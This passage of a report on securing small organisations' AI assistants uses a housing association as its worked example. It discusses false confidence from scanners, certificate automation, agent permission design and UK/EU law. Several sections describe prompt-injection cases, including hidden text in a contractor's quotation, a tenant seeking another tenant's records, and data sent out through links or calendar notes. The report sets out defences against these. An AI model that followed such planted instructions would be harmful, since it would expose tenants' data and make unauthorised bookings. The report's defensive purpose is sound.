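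None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, yet most participants said they had solved the tasks securely. Only eight of the 44 who worked without Copilot recognised that their solution was insecure, compared with three of the 44 who worked with it. Each programmer counts once in each group. The difference is in the same direction as Perry's result, but it wasn't statistically significant. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

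The programmers' confidence was misplaced, but most of it was there without the tool. That weakens the claim that automation causes false confidence. It also means that taking a tool away from an overconfident person won't necessarily make them careful.

With Copilot, 20 of 22 participants got the Gmail program to work, compared with ten of 22 without it. All of the programs that the researchers checked had security flaws, so Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure programs without clearly changing participants' opinions of their own code. An operator could face the same problem. If a tool helps the housing association get its assistant running when it would otherwise have given up, the assistant puts the tenants' data at risk.

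Programmers and chatbot operators can both see that a system works, but neither can easily see that it's insecure. Programmers can at least read the code, while an office manager usually can't read a filter's rules. A scanner also seems more likely to reassure its user than a coding assistant does, because it gives a verdict on safety.

On the other hand, a person who runs a scanner is already thinking about security, whereas only two of the 44 programmers deliberately raised it in their requests to Copilot. A scanner can also make people less confident. If the manager sees 40 successful attacks, she'll probably postpone the launch, and a score that exaggerates the danger may stop her from using a system that is safe enough. Only a good result can create false confidence, and a good result may be misleading, for example because the evaluator missed successful attacks.

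None of these studies measured false confidence among people who use AI scanners, guardrails or rule generators. Their participants were students in simulators, radiologists, antivirus users and programmers, so the findings apply to users of AI security tools only by analogy. Researchers could test the question directly by giving some office managers a clean scan report for an AI assistant and others no report, then comparing the permissions each group grants the assistant.

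### Compared with having no protection

Without a flawed tool, many small organisations would have nothing in its place, rather than a security expert. Many of them already put AI into use without a formal review, so there may be few precautions for a scanner to displace.

A crude check can also catch basic mistakes. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes Moltbook, a social network that its creator built with AI. In January 2026, within three days of its launch, a breach exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook's database had no row-level security, so even a scan that checked only whether a rule existed, as Lovable's reportedly did, would have found the problem.

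Whether a flawed tool does more harm than good depends on how much protection it adds and how much its user's behaviour changes. The expected loss is:

expected loss = number of attacks × share that succeed × average damage

Suppose a tool stops a share s of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the operator's response multiplies her exposure by k. Exposure here means the number of attacks that would succeed without the tool, times the average damage from each. The tool makes her worse off when:

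k × (1 − s) > 1

A tool that stops 60% of otherwise successful attacks does net harm only if exposure grows to more than 2.5 times its original level. If the tool stops 90%, exposure has to grow more than tenfold.

In this invented example, ten attacks a year would succeed against the association's assistant without a guardrail, and the guardrail stops six of them. The average damage depends on what the assistant can reach.

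| What the assistant can reach | Average damage | Yearly loss without the guardrail | Yearly loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook only | £100 | £1,000 | £400 |
| Handbook and calendar | £200 | £2,000 | £800 |
| Handbook, calendar and correspondence | £400 | £4,000 | £1,600 |

If the guardrail makes the manager confident enough to connect the calendar, the association's expected loss still falls from £1,000 to £800. If she also connects the correspondence, the expected loss rises to £1,600, and false confidence has cost more than the guardrail saved. But if she would have connected everything anyway, the guardrail reduces the expected loss from £4,000 to £1,600.

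The same loss can therefore count for or against the tool, depending on what the operator would have done without it. None of the evidence shows which kind of operator is more common. The table also leaves out the benefits of a more capable assistant. If automatic bookings save the association several thousand pounds a year in staff time, connecting the calendar may be a sensible risk despite any increase in the expected loss.

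A scanner without a guardrail is harder to defend on these terms, because it stops no attacks, and its s is zero, until somebody acts on the findings. If a clean scan only makes the manager more willing to connect more files, no added protection offsets any increase in exposure. But a scan that finds a serious fault may do far more good than a guardrail if she gets the fault fixed.

### Reports that make people check

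A general warning that the tool can make mistakes probably won't do much. The students in Skitka's study were given that warning and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. A disclaimer at the bottom of a scan report is likely to have even less effect, because the reader, unlike those students, has no gauge to check the tool against.

Some measures have worked better. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring software, reviews what researchers have tried in other fields. In flight simulations, people were less prone to automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Explaining automation bias to people and encouraging them to verify the system's output also helped. Adding a second crew member didn't, so a colleague looking at the same dashboard may not improve the office manager's decision.

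The finding on responsibility is a reason to worry about promises of security for people who know nothing about security. If people check more when they are accountable for the result, they probably check less when they believe the supplier is. A report could counter this by listing the decisions left to the operator, with a request that a named person accept each one.

Encouraging readers to verify is useful only if they have a way to do it. "Review your access controls" would mean little to the office manager. If she were told to log in as one test tenant and ask for another's record, the result would give her evidence that doesn't depend on the scanner.

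By the same reasoning, a report should list what wasn't tested next to the result, along with the highest attack success rate that the result still allows. A clean score could carry the note "We didn't test contractors' quotations or the calendar." That wording should make it harder to treat the result as approval to connect the calendar. The studies above didn't test such reports, so the benefit is an inference from flight-simulator studies.

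A tool can list only the gaps its makers know about. Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review 38 participants' programs and improve them according to best practice. In the secure-connection task, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified security protocol. It corrected only 42% of the programs that failed to check the server's name, though it often gave relevant advice about the rest. In the Gmail task, it didn't mention three of the flaws. A non-expert who watched it fix the security protocol might reasonably think the review was complete.

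Security advice also helps only if someone follows it. One of the two programmers who deliberately brought up security asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail program. Copilot recommended safer storage for passwords and similar secrets, but the programmer ended the task without changing anything. This was one person in an experiment with no real users to protect. Still, an office manager with a payroll to run could easily ignore such recommendations too.

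Software can make some of the next steps compulsory. An app builder could block publication until an automatic test has tried and failed to read another user's data. Palmer's script ran a similar test by requesting everything in each app's database and checking what came back. The result is also easier to understand than "access rule present", because it could be reported as "a stranger requested all the tenants' records and received none".

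## Can the decisions be removed or handed to someone else?

Software can sometimes take a security decision away from a non-expert. It has done this with web certificates and browser updates, which many people used to handle late, badly or not at all.

### Certificates and updates

Before a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it checks the site's certificate, a file issued by a certificate authority that ties the site's address to its encryption key. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* that in mid-2015, a one-year certificate from one of the five largest authorities cost $178 on average. Someone also had to create a key, prove that the organisation controlled the address, install the certificate, and repeat the process about once a year. The paper reports that around 20% of certificates expired before their owners renewed them.

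Aas and colleagues built Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates entirely by software. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves control of the address, installs the file and later renews it. Only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the old certificate had expired. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt now covers more than 700 million websites. The encrypted share of page loads has risen from 39% when the service started to over 95% in many parts of the world, an increase he says is only partly due to Let's Encrypt. Willison's *10 Years of Let's Encrypt* gives a lower current figure of about 80% for Firefox traffic.

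In *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot*, Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues (2019) asked 31 computer science students to set up encryption on a web server twice, once by hand and once with Certbot, a program that obtains and installs Let's Encrypt certificates. With Certbot, 28 succeeded (90%), compared with 16 by hand (52%). All 16 who succeeded by hand also succeeded with Certbot, and their median time was 18 minutes with Certbot and 65 minutes by hand.

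The students still made mistakes in the one choice Certbot left to them, which addresses the certificate should cover. Most sites answer both with and without "www" at the front, but 13 of the 28 students named only one form, and Certbot didn't mention the other. Three of the 16 students who completed both tasks ended up with a certificate that didn't match the server's address, so a browser would have shown a warning. None of the 16 made this mistake when working by hand, because the tutorials they followed included both forms.

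These students also weren't beginners. All 31 could log in to a remote server by typing commands. The digital rights group EFF, which makes Certbot, set a similar standard when it recruited seven volunteers to test the tool. They needed no experience with encryption, but they already had to be running a web server, so the housing association's office manager might not have qualified.

Browser updates require even less of the user. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) used Google's server logs to compare how quickly users of four browsers moved to new versions. Google's Chrome checked for updates every five hours and installed them without asking. Firefox asked for a click, and Opera sent users through about ten decisions, as if installing it for the first time. *New Browser Security Paper* (Frei, 2009) reports that 97% of Chrome users had the latest minor version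 21 days after its release, compared with 85% of Firefox users. Duebendorfer worked for Google, but the result is plausible because Chrome users had almost nothing to do and, at the time, no way to refuse.

### Why it worked, and whether AI is similar

Certificates and updates produce a result that anyone can check. A browser either accepts a certificate or shows a warning. Updates leave a version number, which researchers can check remotely for missing fixes. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) does this with publicly reachable servers that run Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machines. An old version number doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw on that server, and a computer with an updated program may still hold a second, unpatched copy of it (Dumitraș, 2015). Even so, these checks give far better evidence than anything available for prompt injection,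 because no number shows whether a model will follow a hidden instruction in a contractor's quotation.

Nearly everyone also needs the same thing. Encryption suits almost every website, and the newest version suits almost every browser user. Some people have good reasons to refuse an update. Duebendorfer and Frei heard from users whose updates had broken something or interrupted a presentation, and some developers need to test old versions. These are exceptions, but organisations that run AI assistants disagree about ordinary cases. The housing association wants to let a carer report a leak for a tenant, while a bank would want to turn away somebody who asked about another person's account.

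Let's Encrypt also needs people to maintain it. The non-profit behind it spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff in May 2019. An AI assistant's supplier can maintain the model and the filters, but only the association knows that a contractor's contract ended in June.

Let's Encrypt also promises only that whoever requested a certificate controlled the address. Some authorities issue certificates that also vouch for the organisation, but Let's Encrypt doesn't, because a person has to check documents for those. A fraudulent site can therefore have a valid certificate, and Aas and colleagues cite measurements in which more than half of phishing sites used encryption. They welcome browsers' move away from marking encrypted sites with a reassuring symbol, because users might take it as approval of the content. A seller of AI security could likewise promise only that no tenant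 can open another tenant's record, which a test can check, rather than that the assistant is secure.

That promise is possible because software outside the model can enforce it. Much of what software can take over from the office manager can also be enforced outside the model.

### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Its main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger harmful actions. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and it recommends restricting what agents can do.

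The simplest restriction is read-only access. If the assistant's account can open the calendar but not change it, no prompt can make the assistant cancel a booking. It can still reveal whatever it reads, so read-only access to the arrears files would stop it from changing them but not from disclosing tenants' information.

Tying access to the logged-in user protects the tenants, because the software looks up records with the rights of the person asking instead of through one account that can open everything. If the tenant of Flat 12 writes a prompt injection that asks for Flat 14's arrears, the model may follow it, but the database returns nothing for the model to reveal. This protection depends on the login, since anyone with the tenant's password would see what the tenant sees.

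Human approval suits actions that are rare and expensive. The approval screen should show the contractor, price and address from the actual booking request, because a summary written by a fooled model could describe a £900 call-out as a routine visit. The association also has to limit the number of approvals. An office manager who clicks "approve" 40 times a day will probably stop reading, much as the students in the flight simulator stopped checking their gauges.

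A policy engine can enforce these limits. Mondl and colleagues set theirs to block the agent's action whenever the engine fails, so a breakdown stops bookings rather than letting all of them through. They acknowledge that the engine can't control what the assistant writes in a reply, and that their policy language, Cedar, keeps no memory of earlier steps. A rule such as "book only after the tenant has confirmed" therefore needs other software to record the confirmation. Based on field tests, they warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off entirely.

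### The dangerous combination

Operators can quickly test a design by checking whether an agent combines untrusted text, sensitive information and contact with the outside, known as the lethal trifecta. The rule is that every agent should lack at least one of the three. If an agent reads no untrusted text, an attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it can't reach sensitive information, there is nothing to steal, and if it can't communicate with the outside, it can't send stolen data out.

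An office manager can apply this without understanding language models, but she needs to recognise every way data can leave. Email and web searches are obvious routes. A link or picture in a reply can also carry data in its web address, which the user's browser sends to the site that hosts it. The note in a calendar booking is another route because the contractor reads it, and the dishonest contractor planned to collect phone numbers that way.

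Applying the rule also takes some judgement. When a tenant logs in and asks about her own rent, she is typing untrusted text to an assistant that can access sensitive data and reply to her. All three conditions are present, but if the assistant cannot access anyone else's data, she can receive only her own. The rule also covers only theft of information. An agent with no access to sensitive data could still book 40 plumbers in a night, so it needs limits on its actions too.

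### The housing association's assistant, redesigned

The association's current assistant reads contractors' letters, can open years of tenants' correspondence and writes notes that contractors see. Splitting it into separate parts means no single part does all three.

| Part | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public question page | Handbook and repairs policy, in a folder that only staff can change | Reply in plain text, without links or pictures |
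| Repair booking for logged-in tenants | The tenant's message, their own bookings and free slots | Propose one repair, which ordinary software checks and books |
| Quotation reader for staff | One contractor's quotation at a time | Fill in a form with price, date and type of work |

In the booking part, the model only chooses the type of repair and a time from fixed lists, and it can't write free text into the calendar. Ordinary software adds the address and phone number from the tenant database and shows the result to the tenant, who presses a button to confirm. The software accepts one booking per home per day and sends anything above a set price to the office manager.

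If the contractor sends his quotation with the white text, the quotation reader may follow the hidden instruction, but it has no access to tenants' phone numbers or a calendar, and its form has no field for a recommendation. At worst, it can enter a false price or date, which the manager can catch by comparing the form with the visible quotation before she chooses a contractor.

The tenant who claims that every fault is now an emergency may do slightly better, because the model could label a dripping tap as urgent. The limits would then allow only one unnecessary visit, below the approval price. If that visit costs £90, the association may decide to accept the occasional loss, because a stricter rule would also delay real emergencies.

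A manipulated model can still give false information. A visitor could get the public page to announce free plumbing for everyone, take a screenshot of the reply and complain when the service isn't provided. Limits on access or action don't prevent this, so a filter and clear wording on the page remain useful.

### What the association gives up

The old assistant could answer "Why is my repair late?" by searching the correspondence. The new one has access only to the booking, which shows that the repair is due on Thursday, so the tenant has to phone to learn that the contractor is waiting for a part. Tenants can't cancel or move bookings through the new assistant. A tenant's daughter can't report a leak unless the association gives her her own login, and tenants who never set up a login still have to phone.

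Staff also lose some convenience, because the quotation reader can't compare a quotation with the association's earlier letters to the same contractor, as the old assistant could. Somebody has to maintain the folder of approved documents, create logins and remove access for people who move out.

The approvals also take time. If tenants book ten repairs a day and each approval takes two minutes, the manager would spend 20 minutes a day approving all of them. If only one in ten is above the price limit, she spends two minutes. These figures are invented, but she could easily find the real ones by counting a month of repairs before setting the limit.

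The Ravical author argues in the TechRadar piece that a firm risks more by doing nothing about AI than by using it badly. The redesigned assistant is a third option. It no longer answers from old letters, but tenants can still read about the repairs policy and book a plumber when the office is closed.

The main difficulty is that the office manager can't build it. Someone has to connect the login, the database and the calendar correctly. A supplier could do this once and sell the result to many landlords, as large website hosts obtained certificates for all their customers without involving them.

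### A shared platform for small businesses

Xie and colleagues, whose chatbot experiment showed how much written instructions matter, built their platform for this purpose. A business registers, uploads its documents and sets up a chatbot without writing code. Many businesses share the same inexpensive computers, which are at different sites and connected by an encrypted network. The platform runs its services in closed-off compartments called containers and is designed to let each chatbot reach only its own business's data.

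Its operators also make several security decisions for every customer. When a business uploads documents, the platform looks for obvious personal details and removes or disguises them. When somebody asks a question, a detector called GenTel-Shield checks the question and the retrieved passages for injections and blocks anything suspicious. The rest goes to the model with the platform's written instructions.

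In the test with the Australian sports retailer, the detector alone caught 204 of the 250 attacks (81.6%) and wrongly blocked one genuine query. The written instructions alone missed at most one attack and blocked no genuine queries. With both defences, the chatbot caught every attack, at most one more than with the instructions alone, but blocked one genuine query.

Xie and colleagues still recommend using both. They expect the hand-tuned instructions to transfer less reliably to other businesses or new attacks, while the detector needs no tuning. This expectation is reasonable, but the test can't confirm it because the attacks came from the same study that introduced the detector. Attacks from another source would have more fairly tested how well the detector handles unfamiliar ones.

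The experiment also left out the parts of the platform that matter most for this question. Xie and colleagues warn that leaks between customers are a particular danger of sharing a platform, but they had only one customer and reported no attempt by one business to reach another's files. The researchers who built the platform configured its defences themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a shopkeeper could register and get an equally safe chatbot.

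Their results on speed are hard to interpret. The reported response times, 243 to 688 seconds, are implausibly long for a single answer from a shop's chatbot and may be totals for many queries. The platform appeared faster than an ordinary server, but both set-ups called models through an outside provider's interface, so the difference may come from the network or from how busy the provider was.

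Such a platform could supply the housing association's public question page, but it wouldn't book repairs. Xie and colleagues designed theirs to answer questions within a narrow subject and say it isn't meant for making high-stakes decisions without a person. The code is openly available, but that helps the association only if someone else runs the platform, because running it means managing a cluster of servers, which is harder than the office manager's original task.

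### Large providers and managed services

The large cloud providers that supply filters and other safeguards with their models have far bigger security teams than a small landlord could afford, and they can correct a fault for all customers in one day. But they can't know which of the association's folders contain medical letters. If the manager connects the whole drive, the assistant can read those letters even with the safeguards in place.

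A managed security service is a company that monitors its customers' systems, investigates alerts and helps with incidents. Its staff could have disabled the association's faulty assistant on a Friday evening. They could also review the account's permissions, which a filter doesn't do. But a service that is good at monitoring email and laptops may have little experience with prompt injection, so the association would have to ask what the service would do about a strange booking.

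This is the most expensive choice because it requires human time. The specialists who attacked models for *Render Before Reading* cost about $140 an hour. At that rate, four hours a month would cost about $6,700 a year. A service can charge each customer less if software handles most alerts, but the customer then gets less of the human judgement it is paying for.

| Arrangement | What the supplier takes over | What the association still does | If the supplier fails |
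|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chatbot platform | Hosting, separation between customers, filters, instructions | Chooses the documents and says who may see them | All customers may be exposed together |
| Large provider's defaults | The model, standard filters, updates | Connects files and tools, sets permissions | The assistant stops or runs without a filter |
| Managed security service | Watching, investigating, first response | Explains what is normal, decides what to restore | Nobody may be watching, although the association thinks someone is |

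Sharing a supplier can make breaches rarer, but a single breach can then expose every customer at once. To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 organisations each run their own assistant, and each has a 4% chance of a serious breach in a year. About 40 of them will have one each year, at different times. Now suppose all 1,000 move to a shared platform whose specialists reduce the chance to 1%, and a breach of the platform exposes everybody. Most years will pass without a breach, but in about one year in a hundred all 1,000 organisations will suffer one. The association's own risk falls from 4% to 1%, but if a breach does happen, it will need the supplier's help at the same time as 999 other organisations.

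The same applies to attacks that get past a shared filter. Someone who finds a wording that works against one customer can try it on the others the same day. But once the central team notices, it can block that wording for everyone, which 1,000 office managers working separately would be unlikely to do.

Let's Encrypt also had a shared failure on 8 May 2026, when it stopped issuing certificates for nearly two and a half hours after finding a problem with one of its own certificates, according to VPNCentral's *Let’s Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). The certificates it had already issued kept working. Since they last up to 90 days, a website that renews in good time can easily wait a few hours. But an AI assistant needs its provider for every reply, so during an outage the association has to go back to its telephone line.

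Relying on one provider also makes it harder to leave. Before signing, the association should find out whether it can take its documents, access rules and logs elsewhere, how much notice it gets before the provider changes the model, and whether it can switch the assistant off itself. Its documents are easy to move, but rules written for one provider's filter may not work in another's, and somebody would have to test them again.

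### What the law leaves with the operator

Hiring a supplier doesn't transfer the association's responsibility for tenants' data. Under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must protect it with measures that suit the risk. It may use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees. If a breach is likely to put people at risk, the organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach. The supplier has duties too, but the association can't answer a complaint by citing a scan report.

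The British government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, goes into more detail. Its 13 voluntary principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The association would probably be a "system operator" under the code, meaning an organisation that deploys an AI system in its own operations. The code calls for operators to train their staff, give the system only the permissions it needs, test it before use, keep logs, and have a plan for incidents and recovery. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223, which is also voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

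Neither document exempts small organisations, though an operator that buys a finished product can leave much of the technical work to the developer. An automatic scan would help with the requirement to test, but the code also recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system. Scanning also doesn't cover training people, reducing permissions or writing an incident plan. Of the tools discussed so far, a policy engine helps most with the requirement on permissions, but someone still has to decide what the permissions should be.

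The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its duties for deployers (organisations that use AI in their work) apply only to high-risk systems. A deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may present a serious risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software can store the logs and raise alerts, but it can't replace these people. Small companies face lower maximum fines but must still meet these duties.

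*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reported that amendments had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A repairs assistant is probably not high-risk, but a system that assesses whether people qualify for public housing assistance could be. A landlord might therefore take on the high-risk duties just by letting its assistant rank applicants.

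The Act as adopted in 2024 also required deployers of any AI system to ensure their staff understood AI well enough for their work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI training for staff, so the wording of Article 4 may have changed and is worth checking. The Act generally does not cover a British landlord that serves only tenants in Britain, but it does cover a similar landlord in Dublin.

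The Dublin landlord should also check whether it is a provider or a deployer. If it commissions an assistant and puts it into service under its own name, the Act may treat the landlord as the provider, even though another company wrote all the code. Providers have heavier duties than deployers, including for ordinary chatbots. They must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Rebranding a supplier's chatbot could therefore raise a legal question that no security tool would flag.
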